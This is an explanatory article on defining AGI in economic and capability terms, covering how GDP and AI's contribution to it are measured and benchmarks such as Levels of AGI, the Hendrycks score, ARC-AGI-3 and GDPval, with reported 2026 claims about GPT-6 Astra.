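# Economic definitions of AGI and the measurement of AI's contribution to GDP

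## What GDP measures and why AGI has been defined in economic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, but there is no settled definition of what would count. Many researchers judge a system by its performance on tests. Others look at how much paid work AI can perform, how much money it earns, or how fast output grows because of it. Anyone who uses these economic criteria soon needs to know what goes into gross domestic product (GDP), the official measure of what a country produces.

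OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The next day, Stratechery published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, in which Brockman said "we're into the AGI era now", though he allowed that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next. On 7 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reproduces the whole post, much of which is about the number of Nvidia chips behind the model. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. A sceptical opinion piece from the Indian broadcaster NDTV recalled a podcast in March on which the host asked Huang whether an AI able to launch and run a billion-dollar company would count, and Huang said we were already there.

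The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither Huang nor Brockman named a test for the September claims, then compared Astra with the many tests researchers have proposed. Brockman was fairly open about the vagueness, and said that people have their own definitions. Earlier in the same interview, he had praised Alan Turing for replacing the undefined word "intelligent" with a test anyone could run. Researchers have tried many times to do the same for AGI, but none of their tests has won general acceptance.

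Meanwhile the US economy was growing at ordinary rates. When Huang posted, the latest official figure was 1.5% a year, for April to June, according to the release history in *GDP Price Index* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026). The Bureau (BEA), which compiles US GDP, raised that figure to 2.2% on 30 September. For July to September it published 3.4% and then, in late November, 4.3%. The last figure is high, but growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 0.1% at the start of 2025, 4% one quarter later, and 0.2% by the end of that year.

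### Value added and spending

GDP is the market value of what an economy produces in a given period. The difficulty is adding it up without counting anything twice. *Measuring the Economy* (McCulla and Smith, 2015), the BEA's primer, explains this using the example of bread. A farmer grows wheat and sells it to a miller for $1. The miller sells the flour to a baker for $3, and the baker sells the bread to a shopper for $7.

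| Producer | Bought in | Sales | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Miller | $1 | $3 | $2 |
| Baker | $3 | $7 | $4 |
| Total | $4 | $11 | $7 |

The sales total $11, but that counts the wheat three times and the flour twice. Wheat and flour are intermediate inputs here, meaning goods that a producer buys and uses up in making something else. Each producer's value added is its sales minus the cost of these inputs. GDP is the sum of value added, $7, which equals both what the shopper paid for the bread and what the farmer, the miller and the baker earned in total.

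Statisticians use all three methods of calculating GDP, which in principle give the same total. Fox and McCulla (2019), in *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts*, note that the results differ a little in practice because the data sources and their timing differ. They also show how far sales overstate production. In 2007, gross output, a sales-like total for all US industries, was $26.2 trillion, while GDP was $14.5 trillion. An AI company's revenue is therefore a poor guide to what the company adds to GDP. GDP also excludes much useful work, including housework and the care of one's own children.

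News reports mostly use the spending route:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Consumption is what households buy. Investment is spending on things that last, such as buildings, machines and software, plus any change in stocks of unsold goods. This sum excludes the flour because it includes only purchases by final users.

GDP subtracts imports to cancel spending on them that is already counted elsewhere in the sum, so the minus sign does not represent a loss. If the shopper buys the local loaf for $7 and a foreign one for $5, consumption is $12, but the country produced only $7 worth of bread. Subtracting the $5 import corrects this. If the shopper had not bought the foreign loaf, consumption would have been $7, imports zero, and GDP still $7. Fox and McCulla explain this with imported cars and add that the dealer's margin stays in GDP. If a shop pays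 $5 for the foreign loaf and sells it for $6, consumption is $13, imports are $5 and GDP is $8, because the shop added $1 of value. Foreign-made servers in a data centre are treated the same way, so the data centre can add much less to GDP than it cost.

### Reading a growth figure

A bakery sells 100 loaves at $7 one year and 102 loaves at $7.21 the next. Its revenue rises from $700 to about $735, or 5%, which is nominal growth, or growth in current dollars. Real growth is the 2% rise in the number of loaves. The deflator is the price index used to convert nominal growth to real growth, and in this case it rises 3%.

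For the third quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) has nominal GDP growing at 6.2% and real GDP at 4.3%, which implies that the prices of what the country produced rose at about 1.8%. (The release also has a price index rising at 2.7%, but that one covers what Americans buy, imports included.)

A change in the deflator can by itself change headline GDP growth. Between its October and November estimates, the BEA raised real growth by 0.9 points but nominal growth by only 0.6, so roughly a third of the upgrade came from prices rather than higher spending. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes investment's upward revision mainly to revised software prices. Brown's account of the same release credits the AI buildout and software investment, along with consumer spending.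 The two accounts seem compatible, but Brown's does not make clear that some of the added growth came from applying a different price index to existing software spending.

Both figures are annual rates. The economy grew about 1.1% between spring and summer, and four such quarters in a row would make 4.3%. The BEA also annualizes dollar amounts. Under the definition in its glossary, Bureau of Economic Analysis (2019), a quarter's spending is reported as the total for a full year at that level, so a quarterly investment figure is about four times the amount spent in that quarter. This matters for defining AGI by a threshold such as 10% growth, because output rises only about 2.4% in a single quarter at a 10% annual rate, much less than in a full year at that rate.

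Reports of growth usually list each component's arithmetic contribution in percentage points, which is roughly its share of GDP times its growth rate. A component that makes up 5% of GDP and grows 20% therefore contributes one point. Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026) reports that consumer spending contributed about 2.5 points in the second quarter of 2026, investment 0.8 and exports 0.5. Imports and, to a small extent, falling government spending subtracted 1.6 points. The same 2.2% can also be split by industry, including 0.57 points from real estate, 0.52 from information and −0.37 from transport and warehousing.

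Neither split measures what caused growth. If nobody had built data centres that spring, some of the electricians and money would have gone into other projects, so growth might have fallen by less than the data centres' contribution. It could also have fallen by more if the building work was supporting spending elsewhere.

### Productivity and growth accounting

Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. If output grows 3% and hours grow 1%, labour productivity grows about 2%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it partly from GDP, as Fox and McCulla mention, so errors in GDP carry over into it.

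Economists also want to know why output per hour rises, and for that they use an identity:

output growth = capital share × capital growth + labour share × labour growth + TFP growth

The capital and labour shares are the portions of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. If the capital share is 0.4 and the labour share is 0.6, and capital grows 4%, hours 1% and output 3%, then capital contributes 1.6 percentage points and labour 0.6, which leaves 0.8 for TFP. Because TFP growth is calculated as a remainder and not observed directly, it includes errors in measuring output, capital or hours as well as the effects of better methods.

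The 2% growth in labour productivity can also be split into two parts. Capital grew three points faster than hours, so workers had more equipment per hour worked, which contributed 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points. TFP contributed the other 0.8 points.

If a rush to build data centres lifts capital growth from 4% to 6% and nothing else changes, output growth rises from 3% to 3.8% and labour productivity growth from 2% to 2.8%, while TFP growth stays at 0.8%. If instead nobody builds anything extra, but AI tools let the same people with the same equipment produce 1% more that year, TFP growth rises to 1.8% and output growth to 4%. The headline figures are almost the same in both cases, and only TFP growth differs substantially.

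### Why people reached for economic definitions

Definitions of AGI fall into four kinds. A capability definition is based on how well a system does on tests of ability, whether or not anyone uses the system. A work-share definition, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, requires AI to be able to do a given share of economically valuable work as well as people or better. An earnings definition requires AI systems to generate a given amount of profit or revenue. A growth definition requires AI to have a given effect on the growth or structure of the whole economy.

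METR's *AGI*, a short survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, includes economic definitions of AGI based on thresholds such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world GDP. It also shows that such definitions go back to at least 1997, when a paper on international security defined AGI to include systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

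Economic definitions appeal partly because the argument over capability has gone on for so long. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*), Musser observes that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. The term has come to cover both generality and level of ability, which are separate. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued in 2023 that AGI had come with language models, and he still holds that view. Ben Goertzel, one of the first researchers to adopt the term, has worked with Astra but finds no creative spark in it.

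Some people have to make decisions before that argument is settled. If two companies agree that their rights will change once AGI exists, their lawyers want an event that an accountant can certify. The $100 billion figure comes from a press report about such an understanding between Microsoft and OpenAI. Forecasters need a question that some public fact will eventually settle, and a finance ministry planning for tax receipts and unemployment has more use for a claim about output and jobs than for a benchmark score. It also helps if the evidence comes from someone other than the people announcing AGI, who may have a financial interest in it. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips and, according to NDTV, put $30 billion into OpenAI's February funding round.

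GDP is observable, but it can lag behind AI progress or misrepresent it. A capability may exist for years before firms reorganise their work around it, and GDP growth may speed up for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Three meanings of "AI's contribution to GDP"

Even with data from the national accounts, "AI's contribution to GDP" can mean three different things, and a number that is right for one can be very wrong for another.

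AI's contribution to GDP most often means spending on the data centres, chips, power equipment and software used to build AI. This spending counts as investment, minus the imported part, and enters GDP when the construction happens, whether or not the finished building ever earns back its cost. Brown's "AI buildout" is a contribution in this sense.

AI's contribution to GDP can also mean the value added by producing AI services. If an AI company sells $10 million of subscriptions and pays $6 million for computing and electricity, its value added is $4 million. The industry breakdown of GDP for the second quarter of 2026 has no entry for AI services, and the closest category, information, also includes telephone companies and film studios. When the customers are businesses, their subscriptions are intermediate inputs, which are subtracted in calculating the customers' own value added. If law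 firms buy all $10 million of subscriptions and produce exactly what they did before, at the same prices, their value added falls by $10 million. That cancels the gain to the AI company and its suppliers, so GDP does not change. A definition of AGI based on earnings could still count the full $10 million.

Finally, GDP includes the output gained by using AI. If a law firm uses AI to handle more cases with the same staff, the gain is counted in the value added of legal services and is not attributed to AI. Growth-based definitions of AGI are mostly meant to capture this gain, though a large enough building boom could also push GDP growth past their thresholds for a while. To measure the gain, an economist has to estimate how many cases the firm would have handled without AI, and make similar estimates for every other industry.

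## Definitions of AGI by capability

Researchers have mostly defined AGI by what a system can do, without reference to the economy. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that people who accept "AI that can match humans at most tasks" can still disagree over which tasks count and which humans set the standard. A team at Google DeepMind, a large group around Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and the researcher François Chollet have each answered those questions differently.

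### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at DeepMind (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and proposed a grid called Levels of AGI. The rows give performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people. The two columns, narrow and general, give generality, which is the range of tasks the system can do at that standard. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

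| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

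Deep Blue played chess better than almost anyone but could do nothing else. The ChatGPT of 2023 would attempt almost any written task, and did most of them at roughly the level of an unskilled person. It is hard to rank the two on a single scale of intelligence, but both fit on the grid, which rates performance and generality separately.

A system qualifies for a level by performing at that level on most cognitive tasks. The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English has to compare well with that of fluent, literate adults. Morris and colleagues thought Competent AGI came closest to what most people mean by AGI. They placed the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, two levels higher, at Exceptional.

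Unlike most economic definitions, the one Morris and colleagues propose depends on what a system can do, not on whether it is deployed. Once someone has shown that a system can do the required tasks, it is an AGI even if nobody uses it. Morris and colleagues did not want the definition to depend on legal, ethical or social obstacles that might keep a capable system from doing a valuable job. Under this rule, "could replace half of all workers" is an acceptable definition, but "has replaced half of all workers" is not.

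Morris and colleagues did not include a test with their grid. They left open which tasks a test should cover and what share a system must pass, though they guessed it would be very high but below 100 percent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their alternative, which has five levels of generality based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

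In March 2026 another DeepMind team, which included Morris and her co-author Shane Legg, proposed a way of testing AI systems in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists ten faculties, among them perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would give an AI system and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks, then calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. The sample would represent adults with at least a high-school education, so for skills that take special training the comparison is easier for the system than the one in the 2023 grid. In programming, for example, the system would be compared mostly with people who cannot program. The paper shows profiles of results only for imaginary systems, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and social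 cognition do not yet exist.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, published scores for real models. They define an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychometrics, the study of mental testing. Psychologists built the theory by looking at which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as short-term memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version has sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and made ten domains from the rest.

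Each domain is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
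| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, meaning that neither could learn something new and remember it later, such as the ending of a story a user had shown it the day before. Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. Calculus is worth 2 points, and not making up facts is worth 4, which neither model earned.

The framework describes tasks but has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available, so two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred this because a fixed set of questions usually fails to cover the whole ability it is meant to test, while graders can switch to better tests as they appear. But nobody has to keep the scores up to date. In August 2026 their website for the definition still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the coevolution paper, from November, still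 relies on the 2025 table. The 57 is therefore a score for one 2025 model and probably a poor guide to current ones.

The most common complaint is that the ten domains are weighted equally. Ten small speed tests, including one that involves drawing circles with a mouse, together carry as many points as all of mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights would be reasonable, but the choice matters less than one might expect. GPT-5 would score about 51 if memory storage were worth 20 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80, and about 60 if memory storage were worth 5. Since AGI requires full marks in every domain, a system with a zero in any of them would not qualify under any weighting.

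Adding up the domains at all is a more serious problem. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the total because it treats abilities as interchangeable, so strength in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point with the example of a system that scores 90 but has no long-term memory, which they compare to a person with amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

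### Efficiency at learning new skills

Chollet objects to measuring skill because developers can produce almost any particular skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, and the resulting system may be useless at anything unfamiliar. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account its starting knowledge, the amount of experience it had and how far the tasks were from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that becomes more skilled is more intelligent. On this view, a program that plays superb chess after millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who plays tolerably after fifty. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but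 doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word.

Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, began in 2019 as a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help. The test remained effective for about five years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation that Chollet co-founded, explains that developers can now get round both the original and its harder 2025 successor by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then training it on the successful solutions, possibly millions of them. The foundation suspects this has happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used the right code for turning the puzzles' numbers into colours, although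 the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to learn by playing what the controls do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. To set the baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public who were new to the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. People could solve every game, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored under 1%.

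Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. A game takes many turns, and a model's private reasoning disappears between turns unless the harness saves it. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write down. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the private reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. Across OpenAI's settings for how much the model reasons, Astra scored 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and at least 96.7% with the adapter.

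Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* discount the higher score because rival developers cannot use the adapter. That is a good reason to compare companies by the standard score, but the adapter's score seems a better guide to what Astra can do, since the human players could also remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. Burnell and colleagues likewise favour testing a whole system with its built-in tools, though they admit this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues are warier because they regard long context windows and web search as workarounds that can mask missing abilities.

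With the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize acknowledges that it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It still does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the benchmark covers only one specific part of AGI. Passing ARC-AGI-3 therefore does not establish that a system is an AGI, though failing it is evidence that the system is not. The foundation plans to move on to harder tests as models improve, which keeps the benchmark useful for research but means that no single version can show that AGI has arrived.

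### Astra against the older tests

The AGI Society's comparison, published on 10 September, covered much more than ARC-AGI-3. It began with the Imitation Game, in which a machine has to converse like a human, and the Lovelace Test, in which it has to create something its designers cannot explain from its design. The Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for both tests. Other tests on its list require a body or participation in everyday life, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen or, in the Nilsson Employment Test, doing the jobs people do for a living. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed a set of ten different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

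Direct results for Astra came from newer benchmarks. Besides its two ARC scores, the Society listed 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. It did not credit Astra with the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI proposed that month, because OpenAI said a stronger internal model had produced the proof and Astra had only formalised and checked it.

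Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports the Society's conclusion that the published evidence does not yet support the claim that Astra is an AGI. For some abilities there was no comparable evidence, which does not show that Astra lacks them. The article also reports that analysts at the research firm Forrester classed Astra as an early form of "competent AGI", citing its ability to learn, collaborate and build tools, but said that its learning lasts only for a session and its collaboration is unreliable. The Society and Forrester seem to disagree less about Astra than about how much a system must do to count as AGI.

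### Who decides whether a system qualifies

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, treats defining AGI as a problem for public institutions, because a regulator or court that uses AGI as a trigger needs a definition that can settle a disputed claim. The paper rates definitions on five criteria of fitness for that job, with particular attention to hidden choices about which humans, which tasks and what testing conditions to use. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it.

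| | Levels of AGI | Hendrycks and colleagues | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which humans | Adults with the relevant skill | A well-educated adult | Median first-time player |
| Which tasks | Most tasks on a list nobody has written | Ten domains, with no fixed questions | Unfamiliar games |
| Testing conditions | Undecided | Largely up to the grader | Two harnesses, reported separately |
| Who wrote it | Staff of an AI company | 33 authors, mostly from universities and nonprofits | A nonprofit foundation |
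| Who certifies | Nobody | Any grader | The foundation |

Levels of AGI is the hardest of the three definitions to verify independently, because it has no agreed test and its authors' employer builds the systems in question. Outsiders can check a score under Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, but nobody has the authority to settle a disagreement between graders. ARC-AGI-3 has the clearest procedure, with an independent body that runs the test and certifies scores but declines to certify AGI. To use any of the three in a contract, the parties would have to add a threshold, a certifier or both.

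Aguilera Briones applied the framework to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported this claim. Levels of AGI, the psychometric definition and Chollet's definition did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive because there was not enough evidence that AI was replacing labour. The exercise used evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on the second ARC test scored 24%, so the result for Chollet's definition needs redoing. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, and says that others would have to repeat the exercise to validate it.

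### Ability and useful work

Capability scores can also be a poor guide to useful work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports the near-perfect ARC result alongside scores of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. They consider this appropriate because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that would make human labour obsolete.

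Morris and colleagues reply that a system can have an ability before anyone buys it. A system that could do an accountant's job is no less able because the law requires a human signature. This is a good answer to those who would wait for sales or job losses before calling a system AGI, but it does not explain away Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench. That score measures ability, since no customer or regulator held Astra back on the test. Morris and colleagues' own principles call for tasks that people value in the real world. They also noted in 2023 that the image generator DALL-E 2 drew at an Expert level in principle but often only at a Competent level in practice, because most users could not write good prompts. Burnell and colleagues want both cognitive tests, to help explain why a system fails, and trials in real workflows, to help predict its economic effects.

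## Definitions by the share of valuable work

Some people define AGI by the work it can do instead of by tests of ability. OpenAI's April 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter still used this wording in September 2026, when the newsletter Tech Trenches (2026) complained that OpenAI had welcomed the "AGI era" without showing that its new model, Astra, met the company's definition.

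OpenAI's wording has varied. *The OpenAI Mission*, by Brockman and Sutskever, refers only to "automated systems", which sounds less demanding than the charter's "highly autonomous" ones. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which defines AGI by capability and doesn't mention work. Most phrases in the charter's definition have at least two sensible readings, and the choice between them can decide whether a system counts as AGI.

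### Autonomous systems that outperform humans

A system might count as highly autonomous if it can finish an assignment without help once somebody has explained it. On a stricter reading, it would also have to work out what needs doing, like an accountant who notices a problem nobody asked about. Aguilera Briones gives the charter only partial marks here, because replacing a worker presumably takes some independence but OpenAI never specified how much.

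The plural "systems" is also a problem because a thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one trade, could together outperform humans at most work without any of them being general in the sense Morris and colleagues had in mind. A single system would have to be general to do all of that work.

The word "humans" in OpenAI's charter could mean the average worker, an experienced professional or the best person in the field. Morris and colleagues chose a demanding interpretation, matching the charter's definition of AGI to performance at the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

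How ties are counted also matters, since to outperform someone strictly means to do better. On GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, an expert compares a model's work with a human professional's and can judge them tied. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the scores for two versions of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, while the other version won 50% and tied 21%. Their scores are 74% and 71% with ties included, but only Pro beat the professionals more than half the time.

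A 60% win rate could also come from a model that always wins on 60 tasks out of 100, or from one that wins 60% of the time on every task. An employer could hand the first model its 60 tasks without checking the results, but would have to check everything the second one produced. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves. They found that AI mostly improved gradually across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow sets of them. If this pattern holds, there may never be a clean list of tasks that AI can do, and the share of work it can do will depend on the success rate required.

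### Most of what?

"Most" literally means more than half, though some forecasters use 90%. Either threshold requires choosing what to count. In a hypothetical economy with 1,000 hours of work a week and 100 kinds of task, an AI system outperforms people only at paperwork, software and analysis.

| Work | Kinds of task | Hours | Hourly wage | Wage bill | AI outperforms people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
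| Paperwork | 20 | 200 | $30 | $6,000 | Yes |
| Software and analysis | 25 | 200 | $80 | $16,000 | Yes |
| Managing and negotiating | 15 | 100 | $60 | $6,000 | No |
| Care and cleaning | 15 | 300 | $20 | $6,000 | No |
| Building and repair | 25 | 200 | $30 | $6,000 | No |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | | $40,000 | |

The system outperforms people at 45% of task types, which account for 40% of hours worked and 55% of wages, so it counts as an AGI only when work is measured by wages. If physical work doesn't count, the last two rows drop out and the system qualifies on all three measures, with 75% of task types, 80% of hours and 79% of wages. It would still miss a 90% threshold on all three measures.

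The charter's definition includes physical work. METR, by contrast, uses AGI to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last for months. METR's definition is easier to meet because it excludes physical work, but harder in almost every other way. "Economically valuable" could also include unpaid housework, which GDP omits, but researchers who have tried to measure AI against the charter's definition have counted only paid work.

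Counting whole jobs makes the test harder again. Suppose everyone who does paperwork or software in the invented economy also spends a tenth of the week calming angry customers, which the AI does badly. The AI can then do nine-tenths of their work but none of their jobs. Experts seem to give very different forecasts depending on whether they are asked about tasks or jobs. In surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but the full automation of labour did not reach even odds until 2116. These forecasts may well be out of date, but the 69-year gap is still odd, because a machine that could do every task ought to be able to do every job.

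### Able to do it, or doing it

The charter's wording suggests that AI need only be able to do the work to count as AGI, as it does for Morris and colleagues. If the definition required adoption, AI would not count until it was doing most of the work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) prefer to measure ability because adoption figures arrive late, since electricity, aircraft and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy.

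Employers can also adopt AI for work that it does no better than people. If a call centre replaces its staff with a chatbot because the chatbot is cheap, even though customers like it less, the change would count towards AGI if the definition is read as measuring adoption, but not if it is read as measuring ability.

The ability reading has its own weakness, because ability is hard to establish. Aguilera Briones doubts that anyone could settle whether AI can feasibly take over an occupation without deploying it there. A test can include only the parts of a job that somebody thought to write down.

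The charter also leaves out price, which the expert surveys included with the words "more cheaply". A system that drafts better contracts than a lawyer at ten times the cost outperforms the lawyer, but no client would use it. The best models are expensive enough for this to matter. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the cost per task on a test of office projects ranged from about $0.04 for the cheapest model to over $31 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which performed best. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think that many tasks already don't justify paying for its successor, Fable 5.2.

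Costs fall fast, though. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI's November model beat GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months earlier, on a benchmark of professional work at less than a third of the cost. For many tasks, a definition that requires a competitive price may give the same answer as one that doesn't, but somewhat later.

### Farm work and the moving basket

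In 1800 most Americans worked on farms. Machines now do most of the work those people did, including the ploughing, reaping and threshing. If the charter had been written in 1800 and tied to a list of that year's work, tractors and combine harvesters would have met its definition of AGI. A combine with a driver is arguably not highly autonomous, but one that steers itself by satellite avoids that objection and still has no general intelligence.

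The farming case depends on a fixed basket, a list of work that never changes. Given time, engineers can cover such a list with narrow machines. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about the electronic calculator, which took over the job of people who did sums for a living but could not do any of their new tasks when they retrained for other work.

A moving basket, which contains whatever people do for pay at the time, has the opposite fault. When a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap and people move to other work, which then makes up most of the valuable work. Suppose a firm pays $50 for drafting reports and $50 for checking them. AI then does the drafting for $1, and the firm spends the $49 it saves on more checking. AI does half the firm's work by last year's weights but only 1% by this year's. Once firms use AI wherever it is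 better and cheaper, the remaining wages go to people it cannot yet replace, so AI's share of the work that people earn wages for is close to zero almost by definition, however capable it is.

The mix of paid work is already changing in the freelance market. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* cites a study in *Management Science* which found that, within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, postings for the writing and coding jobs most exposed to automation had fallen 21% relative to less exposed ones. Listings on Freelancer.com for correcting AI's work rose 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760. One illustrator turned down about $500 to repair 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book, which the client thought would take 15 minutes each. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork,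 found that clients were asking for new combinations of skills and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours.

One reply is to fix the basket of work at a given date. Aguilera Briones describes a threshold, common in forecasting and risk work, that requires AI to be able to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025. Jobs invented later therefore don't change the threshold.

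A basket of work tied to a particular year is still fixed, so in principle a large enough collection of narrow systems could do the work of 2025, as farm machinery can do most of the work of 1800. Covering 2025 would be much harder because its work is far more varied. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without merely having learned the test, would probably have the general skills to take on new jobs as they appeared. This seems true only if a single system does all the work. A dated definition meant to identify general intelligence should probably include that requirement.

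### GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI started from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Within each sector, they selected the occupations with the largest total wages, considering only those for which a language model labeled at least 60% of the O*NET tasks as digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

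Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a professional's finished work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

For the main results, other professionals from the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, taking more than an hour per comparison. The comparisons covered 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time.

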